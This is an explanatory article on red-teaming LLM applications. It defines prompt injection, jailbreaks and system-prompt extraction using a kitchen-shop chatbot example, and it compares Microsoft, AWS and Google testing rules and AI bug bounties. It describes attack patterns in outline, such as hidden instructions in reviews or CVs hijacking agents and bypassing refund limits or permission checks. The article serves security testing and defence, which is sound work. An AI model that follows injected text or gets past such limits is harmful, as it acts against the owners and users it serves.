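# Red-teaming LLM applications: testing system prompts and restrictions under penetration-testing rules

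## What testers of an LLM application are trying to get past

A large language model (LLM) is a program that continues a text, one small fragment at a time. Shops, banks and government offices build products on these models, such as support chatbots, document search and assistants that answer email. Such a product is usually called an LLM application, which consists of the model and its instructions, filters, data sources and tools. Most companies that build one pay a developer such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google for access to a model instead of training their own. They steer the model with a system prompt, which is text placed before the user's messages that sets out the model's role and limits. Users do not normally see the system prompt.

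Companies also pay or invite people to attack their LLM applications, to find weaknesses before malicious attackers do. The testers try to get past an application boundary, meaning any limit the owner wants the application to keep on its instructions, content, data or actions.

### The path of a message

A logged-in customer of an online kitchen goods shop might tell the support chatbot on its website that a kettle arrived dented and ask to send it back. Ordinary software behind the page handles much of the request, though to the customer it looks like a chat with a single program.

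That software first assembles a long text. The text starts with the system prompt, which might be a page on the shop's tone, the topics the bot should keep to and the refunds it may offer. The software then adds descriptions of the tools the model can call, such as an order lookup and a refund function. Next, it searches the shop's help pages for passages about damaged goods and pastes them in, a step called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. Finally, it adds the earlier turns of the chat and the customer's new message. SecureFlag, a security vendor, uses the term "hidden context" for everything in this text that the application supplies and the user does not see.

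The model takes in the whole text and produces a continuation, which may be a reply or a structured request to use a tool, for instance to look up an order number. The model cannot access the order database itself, so the software runs the lookup and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there. Many applications then pass the finished reply through an output filter, a separate program that blocks or replaces text the owner does not want to publish. A filter that checks only replies does not stop tool calls, so a refund can go through before the filter checks any text.

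### Four boundaries

The instructions boundary limits the bot to its intended purpose. The shop's system prompt restricts it to the shop's business, so a tester gets past this boundary by getting the bot to write a limerick about the sea or recite the system prompt.

Content restrictions limit what the bot may say. The shop does not want its bot to swear, so a tester might try to get it to say one mild swear word. These restrictions can come from the model's training, the system prompt or a separate filter.

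To test restrictions on data, the tester can open two dummy accounts, log in to one, and ask the bot about the order on the other. The tester can also test restrictions on the bot's actions. For example, if the shop lets the bot refund up to £20 without human approval, the tester can place a dummy order and try to get £25 back.

Fixed rules in code can check data and actions. The lookup function can reject any order that does not belong to the logged-in account, and the refund function can reject any sum over £20, whatever the model requests. Instructions and content are harder to check because no simple rule can determine whether a reply is off topic or offensive. A program has to judge the text, and its judgement can be wrong.

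### Why a system prompt is a weak boundary

The shop could also skip the hard checks and tell the bot in the system prompt never to refund more than £20. Security specialists advise against this, for reasons that stem from an older flaw called SQL injection.

Programs use SQL to send commands to databases. A carelessly written program builds a command by inserting a visitor's input, such as a username, directly into the SQL. A visitor who types SQL instead of a name can then get the database to run it. Parameterised queries prevent this by sending the command and the username separately, so the database never treats the name as a command.

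In *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, Willison (2022) described the same pattern in LLM applications and proposed the name "prompt injection". Riley Goodside had just posted examples in which text submitted for translation redirected the model to another task. Willison hoped for a fix like the one for SQL injection, with separate slots for the developer's instructions and the user's data. One variant of GPT-3 already had two such slots, but text in the data slot could still override the instructions. By April 2023, Willison had added a note that this separation looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, given how language models were designed at the time.

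In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) compared prompt injection with SQL injection in a post titled *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. Its technical director for platforms research, who signs as David C, explained that a database engine handles commands and data differently, while a language model only predicts the next token (a word or part of one). The system prompt, help page and customer message all reach the model as one sequence of tokens, and nothing in the mechanism enforces a difference between them.

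Developers try to make LLMs distinguish instructions from data. They train models to give instructions priority over anything in the data that looks like an instruction, mark which passages are data, and run detectors that look for injection attempts. David C objects that all three methods impose this distinction on a technology that does not make it itself. David C grants that marking the data can make injection harder, but advises readers to beware of any product that claims to stop prompt injection outright. Readers should also be wary of blocklists of known attack phrases, because attackers can endlessly rephrase their attacks.

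Such measures lower the chance of failure, but repeated attempts make at least one failure more likely. Testers report an attack success rate, which is the share of attempts, or of test cases, in which an attack achieves its goal. If an attack works once in a hundred attempts and each attempt is independent, a person who tries a hundred times has a 63 per cent chance of at least one success. The same weakness therefore has a success rate of 1 per cent when counted by attempts and about 63 per cent when counted by test cases with a hundred attempts each. Retrying leaves traces, such as a string of failed tool calls, which may come from an attacker still refining the method. This is one reason David C recommends logging.

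David C prefers to describe a language model as a "confused deputy", a long-standing term for a program with privileges that someone without them tricks into acting on their behalf. Engineers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but on this view a language model is "inherently confusable", so it is sensible to limit what it can do once confused. The post repeats a rule of thumb from an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. A shop's AI assistant, for example, would have no access to a refund function while reading email from strangers. David C adds that if an owner cannot accept the remaining risk, the job may not suit a language model.

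David C bases this argument on how the models work and hedges it, saying that prompt injection "may never" have a complete fix. The argument includes no figure for how often a well-made system prompt fails under attack, which has to be measured by experiment.

*LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* gives the same conclusion as practical advice. It is an entry in the 2025 list of risks for LLM applications from OWASP (the Open Worldwide Application Security Project), a non-profit that publishes ranked lists of software risks. According to the entry, owners should not treat the system prompt as a secret or use it as a security control, and should keep passwords and access keys out of it. Checks on who may do what should run in systems outside the model that behave predictably and that an auditor can inspect.

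One of OWASP's examples is a banking chatbot whose system prompt contains a transaction limit of $5,000 a day. OWASP warns that an attacker who learns the limit could try to bypass it. The leak matters much less if the bank's payment system rejects a $6,000 transfer no matter what the chatbot requests. If only the prompt enforces the limit, the leak matters a great deal, but the design is at fault even without one. OWASP considers delegating enforcement to the chatbot the fundamental risk. It also points out that an attacker can work out many of the rules without seeing their wording, by using the application and watching how it responds.

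Owners may also have commercial reasons to keep a prompt private. In 2022, Willison expected that a carefully written prompt would be the valuable part of some start-ups' products. But a tester who reports a leaked system prompt still has to show what an attacker gains from the leak.

OWASP published a new edition of the list in August 2026. It renamed the category "hidden context exposure" and ranked it eighth, according to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*. The category now covers tool descriptions and developer instructions as well as the system prompt, and developers should assume that outsiders can discover all of it, SC Media's *OWASP updates Top 10 security risks for LLM applications* reported. Prompt injection stayed first, ahead of sensitive information disclosure and "excessive agency", OWASP's term for an application with more functions, permissions or autonomy than it needs.

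The ranking is partly a poll of experts, though OWASP (2026) announced that this edition also drew on thousands of real incidents. The two kinds of evidence sometimes differ. Prompt injection came first despite relatively few recorded cases, as Infosecurity Magazine noted in *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, so its rank seems to reflect practitioners' concern more than the number of break-ins. Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity, whom OWASP quoted in its announcement, judged that expert opinion and the incident record agree most clearly on excessive agency.

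### Names for the attacks

A jailbreak is an input that makes a model produce what its restrictions forbid, such as a prompt that gets the kitchen shop's bot to swear. A universal jailbreak works across many forbidden questions, while an ordinary one may work for only a single question.

In direct prompt injection, the user types input that overrides the application developer's instructions. The limerick is an example. The poem is harmless and no model developer forbids it, but the user's input has overridden the shop's instructions.

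In indirect prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in a web page, email or file that the application reads while serving someone else, so the attacker doesn't need to open the chatbot. David C gives the example of a recruitment system that scores CVs, where a candidate hides a line of text telling the model to approve their CV. In the shop, an attacker could hide instructions in a product review that the bot retrieves when another customer asks about kettles.

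System-prompt extraction means getting the application to reveal its system prompt. The term describes a result, and direct injection is one way to achieve it. The tester gains information, which may or may not make other attacks possible.

The terms "jailbreaking" and "prompt injection" have been used loosely. OWASP's *LLM01*, in an earlier edition of the OWASP list, gave "jailbreaking" as another name for direct prompt injection. Willison (2024), in *Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing*, objected to treating the two as synonyms. Under his definitions, which maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reprints, prompt injection requires an application that joins untrusted text to a developer's trusted prompt. Someone who talks a bare model, with no system prompt, into producing forbidden content has therefore jailbroken it without prompt injection.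 Willison's sense of jailbreaking covers only the safety limits built into the model itself, which is narrower than the definition above, since an application may add restrictions of its own. A single input can also be both an injection and a jailbreak, if it overrides the shop's instructions and produces content that the model's developer forbids.

The distinction helps testers identify whose limit has failed. The shop wrote the instruction to stick to kitchen goods and can change it, but only the model's developer can retrain the model.

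### Names for the tests, and whose permission they need

A penetration test is an authorised, time-limited attempt to break into a system to find its weaknesses. Red-teaming is testing by acting as an adversary, and for AI it also covers harmful output produced without a break-in. For example, a red-teamer who gets the shop's bot to give dangerous advice on rewiring a kettle has a finding.

Penetration testers work under rules of engagement, which are written terms that state what they may attack, how, when to stop and whom to tell. A standard account is *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It was written for federal agencies, but other organisations may use it voluntarily. In it, Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues (2008) warn that penetration testing often involves real attacks on real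 systems and can damage them or put them out of action. An organisation's own policies usually prohibit such acts. The rules of engagement lift that prohibition for named people and activities. According to NIST's glossary entry *Rules of Engagement (ROE)*, the document "gives the test team authority to conduct defined activities" without further permission.

The template in the guide has places for the schedule, the people to contact, the systems in scope and an "exclude list" of systems that testers must leave alone. It also has places for criteria for halting the test, rules for storing and destroying the data testers collect, and signatures from the test team leader and senior management.

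Other testers have no individual contract. A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders for reporting specified kinds of flaw. A safe harbour is a promise not to take legal action against good-faith testers who follow stated conditions. Companies often offer both, but they can offer either alone.

A signature binds only the party that gives it. The kitchen shop controls its system prompt and its refund limit, while other companies run much of what lies underneath. How permission divides in practice depends on the contracts, but five parties may have a say:

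- The application owner, here the shop, can authorise attacks on its own instructions, filters, accounts and records.
- The cloud host runs the servers, on which each customer has a separate area, or tenant. If part of a system sits on someone else's network, that network's owner usually has to consent in writing as well, Scarfone and colleagues advised, and they saw a similar situation where several organisations share one system. Microsoft's testing rules for its cloud now include a clause on AI boundaries.
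- The model developer may be a different company from the host. Every jailbreak attempt against the shop's bot is also a request to the developer's model, and the developer's terms of use may restrict such requests.
- Tool suppliers run the services that the bot calls on, such as the payment company behind the refund function or the courier's tracking system. A test that triggers a live refund reaches the payment company too.
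- Users have chats and orders in the system that a successful test may expose. Scarfone and colleagues cautioned that testers can capture sensitive data that does not belong to the organisation that commissioned them, and they wanted its lawyers to deal with privacy before testing starts. Dummy accounts reduce the problem, but a tester who is looking for leaks between accounts may still find a real customer's order.

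## What cloud providers' testing rules allow

A company that rents its model usually rents its servers too, and cloud hosts run many customers' systems on the same machines. A careless attack on one customer's chatbot could slow down or expose another customer's systems, so hosts publish rules for customers who want to test their own. Microsoft, Amazon and Google all let customers run penetration tests on at least some services without asking first. Microsoft also encourages testers to get past the restrictions in a system prompt. Amazon and Google have policies against getting past safety filters, but those policies do not mention system prompts.

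### How AI entered Microsoft's rules

Microsoft does not date its rules of engagement, so their history has to come from archived copies. In May 2024, the current version was *Penetration Testing Rules of Engagement*, which addressed customers. It covered eight product families, including Azure (Microsoft's cloud hosting service) and Microsoft 365, but did not list generative AI. Among other tests, it encouraged trying to break out of a shared container, the walled-off space where one customer's code runs on a shared machine. Anyone who succeeded had to report it immediately and "cease digging deeper".

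By April 2025 Microsoft had renamed the document *Penetration Testing and Security Research Rules of Engagement* and made three additions about AI. It added its generative AI service and the assistant Copilot to the scope. It banned extracting training data, training code, or a model's architecture or weights (the learned numbers that determine its output). It also added "attempting to break out of AI system boundaries" to the encouraged activities, with "bypassing restrictions in the system prompt" as an example.

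The April 2025 text also banned testing Microsoft's own assets, whereas the 2024 text had protected only those of other customers. Taken literally, this ban conflicts with the new encouragement to test Copilot's boundaries, because Copilot is a Microsoft asset. Microsoft presumably meant the AI clause as an exception to the ban but did not state this.

The latest version, in a copy from July 2026, is much broader. Microsoft now applies one set of rules to all "Microsoft Online Assets", meaning every product, service and piece of infrastructure that it owns or manages, except LinkedIn, GitHub and Activision Blizzard, which have their own reporting processes. Microsoft has replaced the flat ban on testing its assets with a ban on interacting with systems that testers neither own nor have explicit permission to access. The new version keeps the system-prompt clause and adds an example that encourages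 testing the robustness of AI models by trying to bypass "restrictions or prompts". That wording seems to include restrictions that come from a model's training.

An archived copy shows only that a text existed by a certain day, so we know only that Microsoft added the AI clause between 11 May 2024 and 19 April 2025. Within that period, on 11 March 2025, Microsoft updated the research rules section of its *Copilot Bounty Program* page, but the page's revision history does not describe the change. The broader version appeared between 19 April 2025 and 22 January 2026, the date of Microsoft's earliest archived copy with the July wording. In December 2025, Microsoft's *Evolving our approach to coordinated security research* (2025) extended bounties to all its online services by default. The broader rules fit that policy, but the announcement does not mention a new version of them.

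The penetration-testing rules were late to include AI. Microsoft published *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* in August 2023 and opened the Copilot bounty, which paid outsiders for finding flaws, that October. In May 2024, its penetration-testing rules still did not name AI products.

### Limits on the permission

Microsoft requires all the testing it encourages to stay within the tester's own tenant or assets the tester has explicit authorisation to test. A kitchen shop that runs its support bot in its own Azure tenant meets this condition, as does a security firm with the shop's authorisation, and the same rules apply to both. It is less clear how the condition applies to Copilot, where an outside researcher has only a user account. The Copilot bounty tells researchers to use a personal account, and this instruction presumably authorises them to test that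 product.

Microsoft allows testers to create several accounts or trial tenants and try to access one from another. They may not access data belonging to Microsoft or other customers. Anyone who accesses such data by accident must stop, notify the Microsoft Security Response Center, delete the data and acknowledge the access in the vulnerability report. They may not share what they saw.

Microsoft also bans testers from retrieving, by any means, passwords, keys or other secrets that belong to someone else. A tester who extracts a system prompt might find an access key in it, a design mistake that OWASP warns developers about. The rules do not cover this case, but the procedure for accidental access seems the right one to follow.

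Microsoft prohibits denial-of-service tests, which try to overload a system, and automated testing that generates "excessive traffic", but it doesn't specify how much traffic is excessive. This matters for LLM applications because a tester needs about 300 tries for a 95 per cent chance of seeing an attack work if it succeeds one time in a hundred. Three hundred chat messages are unlikely to strain a large cloud service, but a program that tries many thousands of variations might, and the rules leave Microsoft to decide when that traffic becomes excessive.

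Testers must also stop once they have an initial proof of concept, the smallest demonstration that a flaw is real. The 2024 and 2025 versions gave SQL injection as an example. A tester could prove that the flaw gave administrator access, but could not then use a database feature to run commands on the underlying machine. The current rules drop the example and prohibit any further action that uses the flaw, such as listing internal files, running more code or moving to other systems.

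Microsoft gives no equivalent example for AI. If a researcher logged in to one dummy account gets a Microsoft assistant to reveal a file from their other dummy account, that is already a proof of concept, and asking the assistant what else it can fetch would probably break the rule. In its guidance for Azure customers, Microsoft applies this rule to flaws in its own online services. On that reading, a firm testing the shop's bot may follow a successful injection through to the refund function if the shop has agreed.

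### Whether a tester may keep a system prompt

Someone who gets the shop's bot to write a limerick has bypassed the system prompt but may not know its wording. Microsoft's rules encourage testers to bypass the restrictions but don't mention extracting the prompt's text.

This omission does little harm for the shop's own bot, because the prompt belongs to the shop and its contract with the testers can settle whether they may keep a copy. The question is harder for a prompt that Microsoft wrote for its own service, such as Copilot.

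The ban on taking data without permission gives "configuration files", training data, model weights and system logs as examples, and ends with "any other unauthorized data". A system prompt configures an application, and a developer may well store it in a configuration file. It is also Microsoft's data in the ordinary sense. If the ban covers system prompts, deliberately extracting one is a breach, and a tester who obtains one by accident must delete it and may not share it. The April 2025 list was narrower, ending with "other aspects of the model itself", but that version separately banned deliberate access to any Microsoft data.

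There is also a case for the looser reading. In its severity classification for AI systems, Microsoft states that the ability to extract a service's system prompt "is not considered to be a vulnerability". The Copilot bounty lists such leaks among the findings that typically earn no reward. A company that treated its system prompts as confidential would probably class their exposure as a flaw. It would also be odd to urge people to attack a prompt's restrictions and then punish them when the model's reply includes one.

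But even if Microsoft does not classify something as a vulnerability, testers do not automatically have permission to take it. Microsoft's staff use the classification, which refers anyone who wants to test to the rules of engagement, to rate reports. The strict reading fits the wording of the rules better, although a fragment in a reply during a test Microsoft encourages looks like a weak basis for a complaint.

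Microsoft's *Bounty Program Guidelines* also require researchers to keep submissions confidential while Microsoft deals with them. Researchers may publish a general description after the fix, but must hold back detailed attack code for another 30 days. If Microsoft does not regard a leaked prompt as a vulnerability, it may never issue a fix, so a researcher who submits one could wait indefinitely for permission to publish. A researcher who never submits it avoids that clause but still faces the ban on taking data. Microsoft advises researchers to ask before doing anything its policy does not address, which seems to include publishing a system prompt. Until Microsoft answers, the cautious course is to report the bypass and include only as much of the prompt as is needed to prove it.

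### Notice and authorisation on Azure

Azure customers have not needed approval for a penetration test since 15 June 2017, according to Microsoft's guidance page. They do not have to notify Microsoft either. The page limits the 2017 change to Azure, but the current rules of engagement do not require notice for any Microsoft cloud service.

An outside firm needs explicit written authorisation from the system's owner, and Microsoft advises putting it in the service agreement before testing begins. Microsoft does not grant this permission on a customer's behalf, so the kitchen shop has to authorise the testing of its own bot.

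An authorised test can still be interrupted. Azure runs automated abuse detection on inbound and outbound traffic, and Microsoft acknowledges that it occasionally flags legitimate tests. Azure may also halt an attack in progress, even if the test is valid. A tester who receives an abuse notice should reply with the customer's authorisation and a description of the work, so it helps to have both ready.

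The guidance for Azure's service in China contradicts itself. Microsoft first tells customers that they do not need pre-approval. In the next paragraph, it tells them to submit a request form at least seven days ahead and to test only after Customer Support has approved the request. Microsoft explains that a test can look exactly like a real attack. Further down the page, it again allows testing "without prior approval".

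Most of the text matches the global page almost word for word, but the approval procedure replaces the sentence about 2017. Someone probably adapted the global page and missed the other references to approval. A tester in China should assume that the seven days apply, since the page gives a procedure for them. On both pages, Microsoft encourages customers to test AI system boundaries, among other things.

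### Amazon's list of permitted services

Amazon Web Services (AWS) similarly lets customers run penetration tests against or from resources in their own account without approval, according to its policy summary. They may not test AWS infrastructure outside that account or assess "AWS services themselves". Anyone who finds a flaw in an AWS service must contact AWS's security team immediately.

AWS also limits testing without approval to services on a list. AWS's *Vulnerability Reporting* allows it "for listed services", and AWS's *Penetration Testing*, a page for the US government version of the cloud, refers to "certain services". A May 2024 copy of the list, in an answer on the company's question-and-answer site, AWS re:Post, has eight entries, including rented virtual servers, several databases and Lambda, which runs small pieces of customers' code. A version reproduced by the testing company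 Cobalt had 14 entries by March 2026. Neither version names Bedrock, the AWS service through which customers use models from Amazon and other developers. Both are second-hand copies, so a tester should check AWS's own list before starting.

In *Load and penetration / security testing policies for Connect Customer*, AWS says it does not support any penetration testing by customers of Amazon Connect, a service for running customer contact centres. It gives as reasons the risk of damage and Connect's absence from the list of services that customers may test. If AWS applied the same reasoning to Bedrock, which is also not on the list, customers could not run penetration tests on it either.

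That still leaves open whether a shop may attack its own bot when the bot uses a model on Bedrock. Suppose the shop's software runs on Lambda, which is on the list. The tester targets the shop's instructions and refund limit, but every attack message also goes to the model on Bedrock, which is an AWS service. The ban on testing AWS services probably concerns attacks on Bedrock itself, such as attempts to reach another customer's prompts. AWS does not make this distinction in its summary, so a careful firm would ask AWS for a written answer.

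AWS requires customers to request permission for "other simulated events", a category that includes red-team exercises, simulated phishing and malware testing. AWS probably meant broad simulated attacks on an organisation, but a company that calls its chatbot test "red-teaming" may need to file a form that it could skip for a "penetration test".

AWS's notice periods depend on the kind of test. Network stress tests above its published limits need a request at least 14 business days in advance. Load tests of Connect need approval two weeks ahead and must run between 6 pm and 6 am local time. AWS's *DDoS Simulation Testing Policy* sets separate conditions for simulated floods of traffic. For red-team exercises, AWS asks for a full description of the plan and its risks but does not specify a lead time.

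AWS's separate Responsible AI Policy (2025) causes more trouble for jailbreak tests because it forbids customers to "intentionally circumvent safety filters and functionality" or to prompt models to break AWS's policies. The ban covers other developers' models that AWS supplies, and it has no exception for authorised testers. The policy also requires customers who use AI for consequential decisions, such as hiring or lending, to have suitable safeguards, including testing. It does not explain how to test whether a safeguard holds without trying to circumvent it.

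Getting the shop's bot to write a limerick seems unlikely to breach this policy. Trying to extract dangerous instructions from the underlying model is much closer to what AWS prohibits, even when the bot's owner has ordered the test.

### Google's tighter wording

Google also lets customers run penetration tests without contacting the company, according to its *Cloud Security FAQ*. Tests must affect only the customer's own projects and comply with Google Cloud's acceptable use policy. The FAQ's answer on penetration testing does not mention AI. It is probably several years old, since the page still calls Google Workspace by its former name, "G Suite".

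The acceptable use policy has since become stricter. In the version of 1 July 2025, Google (2025) prohibited customers from disabling, interfering with or circumventing any aspect of its services, but did not mention testing. By 13 October, Google (2025) had also banned testing or reverse-engineering the services "to find limitations or vulnerabilities, or to evade filtering capabilities", except where the customer's agreement expressly permits it. Google (2026) kept this wording in its February version. A later version, now in force, also applies all of these terms to AI agents, which are programs that use a model to carry out tasks.

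The FAQ and the newer ban are consistent if "the Services" means Google's products and a project means what a customer builds on them. Under that reading, a customer may attack its own project but not Google's products. With conventional software, the boundary is usually clear. A shop can look for flaws in its own checkout page without attacking the server software that Google maintains.

The distinction is less clear for an LLM application, because a single message tests both layers. If the shop uses a Google model and a tester gets the bot to swear, the reply may have passed the shop's own output filter, one supplied by Google, or both. Getting past the shop's filter is a test of the project, but getting past Google's looks like evading "filtering capabilities". The tester may not know which filter failed until after the test, if at all.

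Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) also applies to products that refer to it. It bans circumventing safety filters, for example by manipulating a model into breaking Google's policies. Google may make exceptions for educational or scientific reasons, among others, or where the public benefit substantially outweighs the harm. It could decide that a paid test of a shop's chatbot qualifies. The exception in the acceptable use policy is firmer because it depends on a contract, so a testing firm should ask to see its client's agreement with Google and check it for express permission.

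### The providers compared

| Provider | Does it name AI? | Notice | Main forbidden acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes. It encourages attempts to bypass system-prompt restrictions | None | Accessing others' data; extracting training data or weights; excessive automated traffic; going beyond a proof of concept |
| Microsoft, Azure China | Yes, in the testing guidance | Approval at least seven days ahead, though the page also denies that customers need it | Same as Microsoft's general rules |
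| AWS | Not in the testing summary. A separate AI policy bans circumventing safety filters | None for penetration tests of listed services; a request for simulated events; 14 business days for large stress tests | Testing AWS services themselves or infrastructure outside the customer's account; any penetration test of Amazon Connect |
| Google Cloud | Not in the testing FAQ. The acceptable use policy covers AI agents | None | Affecting other customers' projects; testing Google's services for flaws or evading filters unless the contract allows it |

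The rules show what each provider permits, which may differ from what it enforces. None of these documents gives figures for how often a provider has interrupted a valid test, suspended a tester's account or ignored a breach. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* describes automated checks for breaches of AWS's terms or the model developer's, and Google may log prompts that its classifiers flag as suspicious. These systems may not distinguish a jailbreak attempt the shop has authorised from one by a stranger.

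## What model developers invite outsiders to attack

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft run public bug bounties on their own products. These generally pay for attacks that break into a system or harm another user, but not for ordinary jailbreaks. OpenAI and Anthropic also run private programmes that pay vetted researchers for jailbreaks that extract dangerous biological information.

The bounties cover products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Copilot, but not what other companies build on the same models. Microsoft says flaws in "user-created content or applications" typically earn no bounty. A researcher who gets the kitchen shop's bot to swear would have to report it to the shop.

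### OpenAI's reason for excluding jailbreaks

OpenAI opened its first bug bounty in April 2023. Hundreds of people signed up, and they found 14 flaws within 24 hours, as Pringle reported in *OpenAI will pay you to join its ‘bug bounty program’* (2023). OpenAI would not pay for jailbreaks because, as TechTarget quoted it at the time, model safety issues "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". These issues often need substantial research, so OpenAI asked people to report them on a separate form.

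Bug bounties suit ordinary software better than LLMs, because a programmer can often fix an SQL injection flaw with a few lines of code, while a reworded jailbreak may get past a model trained to refuse the original.

By July 2024, OpenAI had put this exclusion under a heading in capitals to make readers stop and not skim. It would not pay researchers for getting the model to say bad things, explain how to do bad things or write malicious code, unless the reply had a "directly verifiable security impact" on a service in scope.

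OpenAI also excluded cases where the model only appears to reveal secrets or run code. A language model can convincingly imitate a server's response when no server is involved. Anyone who reported escaping the sandbox, the walled-off environment where ChatGPT runs Python code, had to include system details showing where the code had run. Testers of other LLM applications need the same caution. If the shop's bot writes that it has refunded £25, the tester still has to check the payment records.

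Jailbreak research was allowed but unpaid. OpenAI's safe harbour covered research into model issues if it followed the company's policy, and OpenAI was willing to reward academic work on model safety "in some very limited cases".

### Anthropic's two programmes

Anthropic has a public bounty for flaws in its "infrastructure and code". The May 2026 version of the rules excludes jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations, which people can report by email instead. Bounty reports must include a working proof of concept, and Anthropic may close reports that are theoretical or written by AI.

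Two notes about Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, show which unwanted actions the company counts as vulnerabilities. Claude Code can ask the user's permission before it runs a command. Anthropic treats a way around that check as a vulnerability, although in May it was already working on a broader fix and warned that new reports would probably count as duplicates. Users can also switch on a mode in which Claude Code edits files without asking. If other software on the machine then runs an edited file, Anthropic considers that the user's responsibility. Either case could end with unwanted code running on someone's computer, but only the first involves the failure of a check the user was relying on.

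Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* is for jailbreaks, and researchers must apply to join. It pays up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak that gets past the company's Constitutional Classifiers, separate filters that screen conversations with the model for dangerous content. Accepted researchers receive a set of harmful questions about biology. To qualify, a jailbreak must draw out detailed answers to a wide range of them, which Anthropic scores for detail and accuracy on an internal scale.

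Testers get free access through a model alias, a separate model name that they use in their requests. The alias reflects the model and filters on Anthropic's most advanced live system, so a jailbreak found there should also work on the public product. It presumably also helps Anthropic tell authorised attacks from real ones. One of the programme's stated aims is to test whether Anthropic's monitoring detects the attacks, so a jailbreak can be informative even when the filters stop it.

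This programme weakens OpenAI's 2023 argument somewhat. Anthropic can pay for individual jailbreaks because it sets the questions, the filters under attack and the scoring. But it does this for only one narrow subject, and nothing in the terms implies that each jailbreak it pays for leads to a lasting fix.

### OpenAI's 50 per cent rule

In March 2026, OpenAI (2026) launched a public Safety Bug Bounty for problems that may not count as security vulnerabilities but could still cause harm. It focuses mainly on agents, such as those that browse websites for a user. OpenAI pays for indirect prompt injection if an attacker's text can hijack a victim's agent at least 50 per cent of the time and make it do something harmful or leak the victim's information.

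The rule helps the staff who review reports, because they can expect to see the attack work within a few tries. It also excludes attacks that would be worth an attacker's time. Suppose hidden text on a shopping site hijacks one visiting agent in five. That rate is too low to earn a reward, but if ten people send their agents to the site, the text has an 89 per cent chance of hijacking at least one of them, assuming the attempts are independent.

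OpenAI's announcement does not specify how many times a researcher should try an attack, and with few tries the measured success rate can easily fall on the wrong side of the 50 per cent threshold. In ten tries, an attack with a true success rate of 60 per cent has about a one-in-six chance of succeeding fewer than five times. An attack with a true rate of 40 per cent has more than a one-in-three chance of succeeding at least five times. With a hundred tries, both chances of error fall below 3 per cent. A careful researcher would therefore report the number of tries along with the percentage.

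The programme also covers agents that take other harmful actions, if the harm is plausible and material, and model replies that reveal proprietary information about OpenAI's reasoning methods. Tests involving MCP (the Model Context Protocol), a standard for connecting models to outside tools, must comply with the terms of any third party involved. The top reward is $7,500, for high-severity, consistently reproducible problems reported with clear steps for fixing them, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*.

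General jailbreaks remain out of scope. OpenAI's examples are getting the model to use rude language or to give information that is easy to find with a search engine. These are the easy cases, and they leave out much of what worries people about jailbreaks. OpenAI may pay for other flaws case by case if there is a direct path to user harm and a discrete fix.

Like Anthropic, OpenAI handles the most dangerous content privately. In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) turned a temporary biology bounty into a standing programme and doubled the reward for a universal jailbreak from $25,000 to $50,000. Participants apply, sign a non-disclosure agreement and try to defeat a predefined set of biosafety tests. Partial successes may earn smaller rewards. The programme began with GPT-5.6 and also covered GPT-5.5 until 27 July. OpenAI planned to extend it to later models.

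Conventional security flaws can earn more. OpenAI raised its top reward from $20,000 to $100,000 in March 2025, according to ITPro's *OpenAI announces five-fold increase in bug bounty reward*. Pogorelec's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026) reports that OpenAI also increased its ordinary rates in November 2026. A critical flaw in a core product such as ChatGPT can now earn a base reward of up to $30,000. The base limit for exceptional cases is still $100,000, but bonuses, including those for report quality and loyalty, can bring the total to $172,000.

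These sums reflect how hard a flaw is to find, how many people are looking and what a researcher could earn elsewhere, as well as how much OpenAI fears the flaw, so they aren't a reliable ranking of its fears. The $7,500 limit for safety reports is especially hard to interpret because OpenAI may move a report to the security programme if the hijacked agent exposes something more serious.

### Google and Microsoft

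In October 2023, Google published a table listing which AI attacks it would and would not pay for. It accepted prompt injections that were invisible to the victim and changed the victim's account or property. It excluded jailbreaks in the user's own session. It also excluded harmful answers that were already available online, reasoning that the AI product had added nothing.

Google started a separate AI Vulnerability Reward Program in October 2025. Its highest category is "rogue actions", in which an attack makes a product do something its user did not want. Google's examples include an indirect injection that gets Google Home to unlock a door and an attack that sends the attacker a summary of someone's email, according to OODA Loop's *Google’s AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K*.

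Google pays a base reward of up to $20,000 for reports of severe rogue actions in flagship products such as Search or Gemini, and multipliers for quality and novelty can raise this to $30,000. Particle News' *Google launches dedicated AI bug bounty with rewards up to $30,000* reported rewards of up to $15,000 for flaws that allow theft of sensitive data, and up to $5,000 for those that enable phishing or model theft. The programme does not cover jailbreaks or hallucinations.

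Microsoft pays between $250 and $30,000 for flaws in the consumer version of Copilot. The amount depends on the type of flaw, its severity and the quality of the report. A critical code injection flaw, which lets an attacker run code, can earn the full $30,000. "Inference manipulation", which covers interfering with a model's response to a request, earns at most $8,000. Microsoft typically pays nothing for a prompt injection that has no security impact on anyone except the attacker.

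Microsoft asks researchers to report flaws in OpenAI's models directly to OpenAI. Someone who uses Copilot to extract forbidden text from an OpenAI model may therefore receive no public bounty from either company. Microsoft accepts reports of harmful content under the label "AI derived harm", but typically doesn't pay for them.

The bounty for the workplace version, Microsoft 365 Copilot, was narrower. It ran from 17 February to 18 March 2026 and was open only to participants in Zero Day Quest, a live hacking event. The reward range was the same, but moderate flaws earned nothing. Microsoft also excluded badly designed agents that users had created. After the event, researchers could still seek a reward under the general bounty policy, which Microsoft had extended to all its online services in December 2025.

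### What a leaked system prompt earns

The bounty for Microsoft 365 Copilot, like the consumer one, typically paid nothing for a leaked system prompt. In a March 2025 copy of Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, extracting a prompt counts "only when sensitive information is present" in it. The October 2023 table had the same wording. A leak could therefore qualify if the prompt contained an access key, but not if it contained only a page on tone and refund policy. These rules predate Google's AI programme, so a researcher should check whether the condition still applies.

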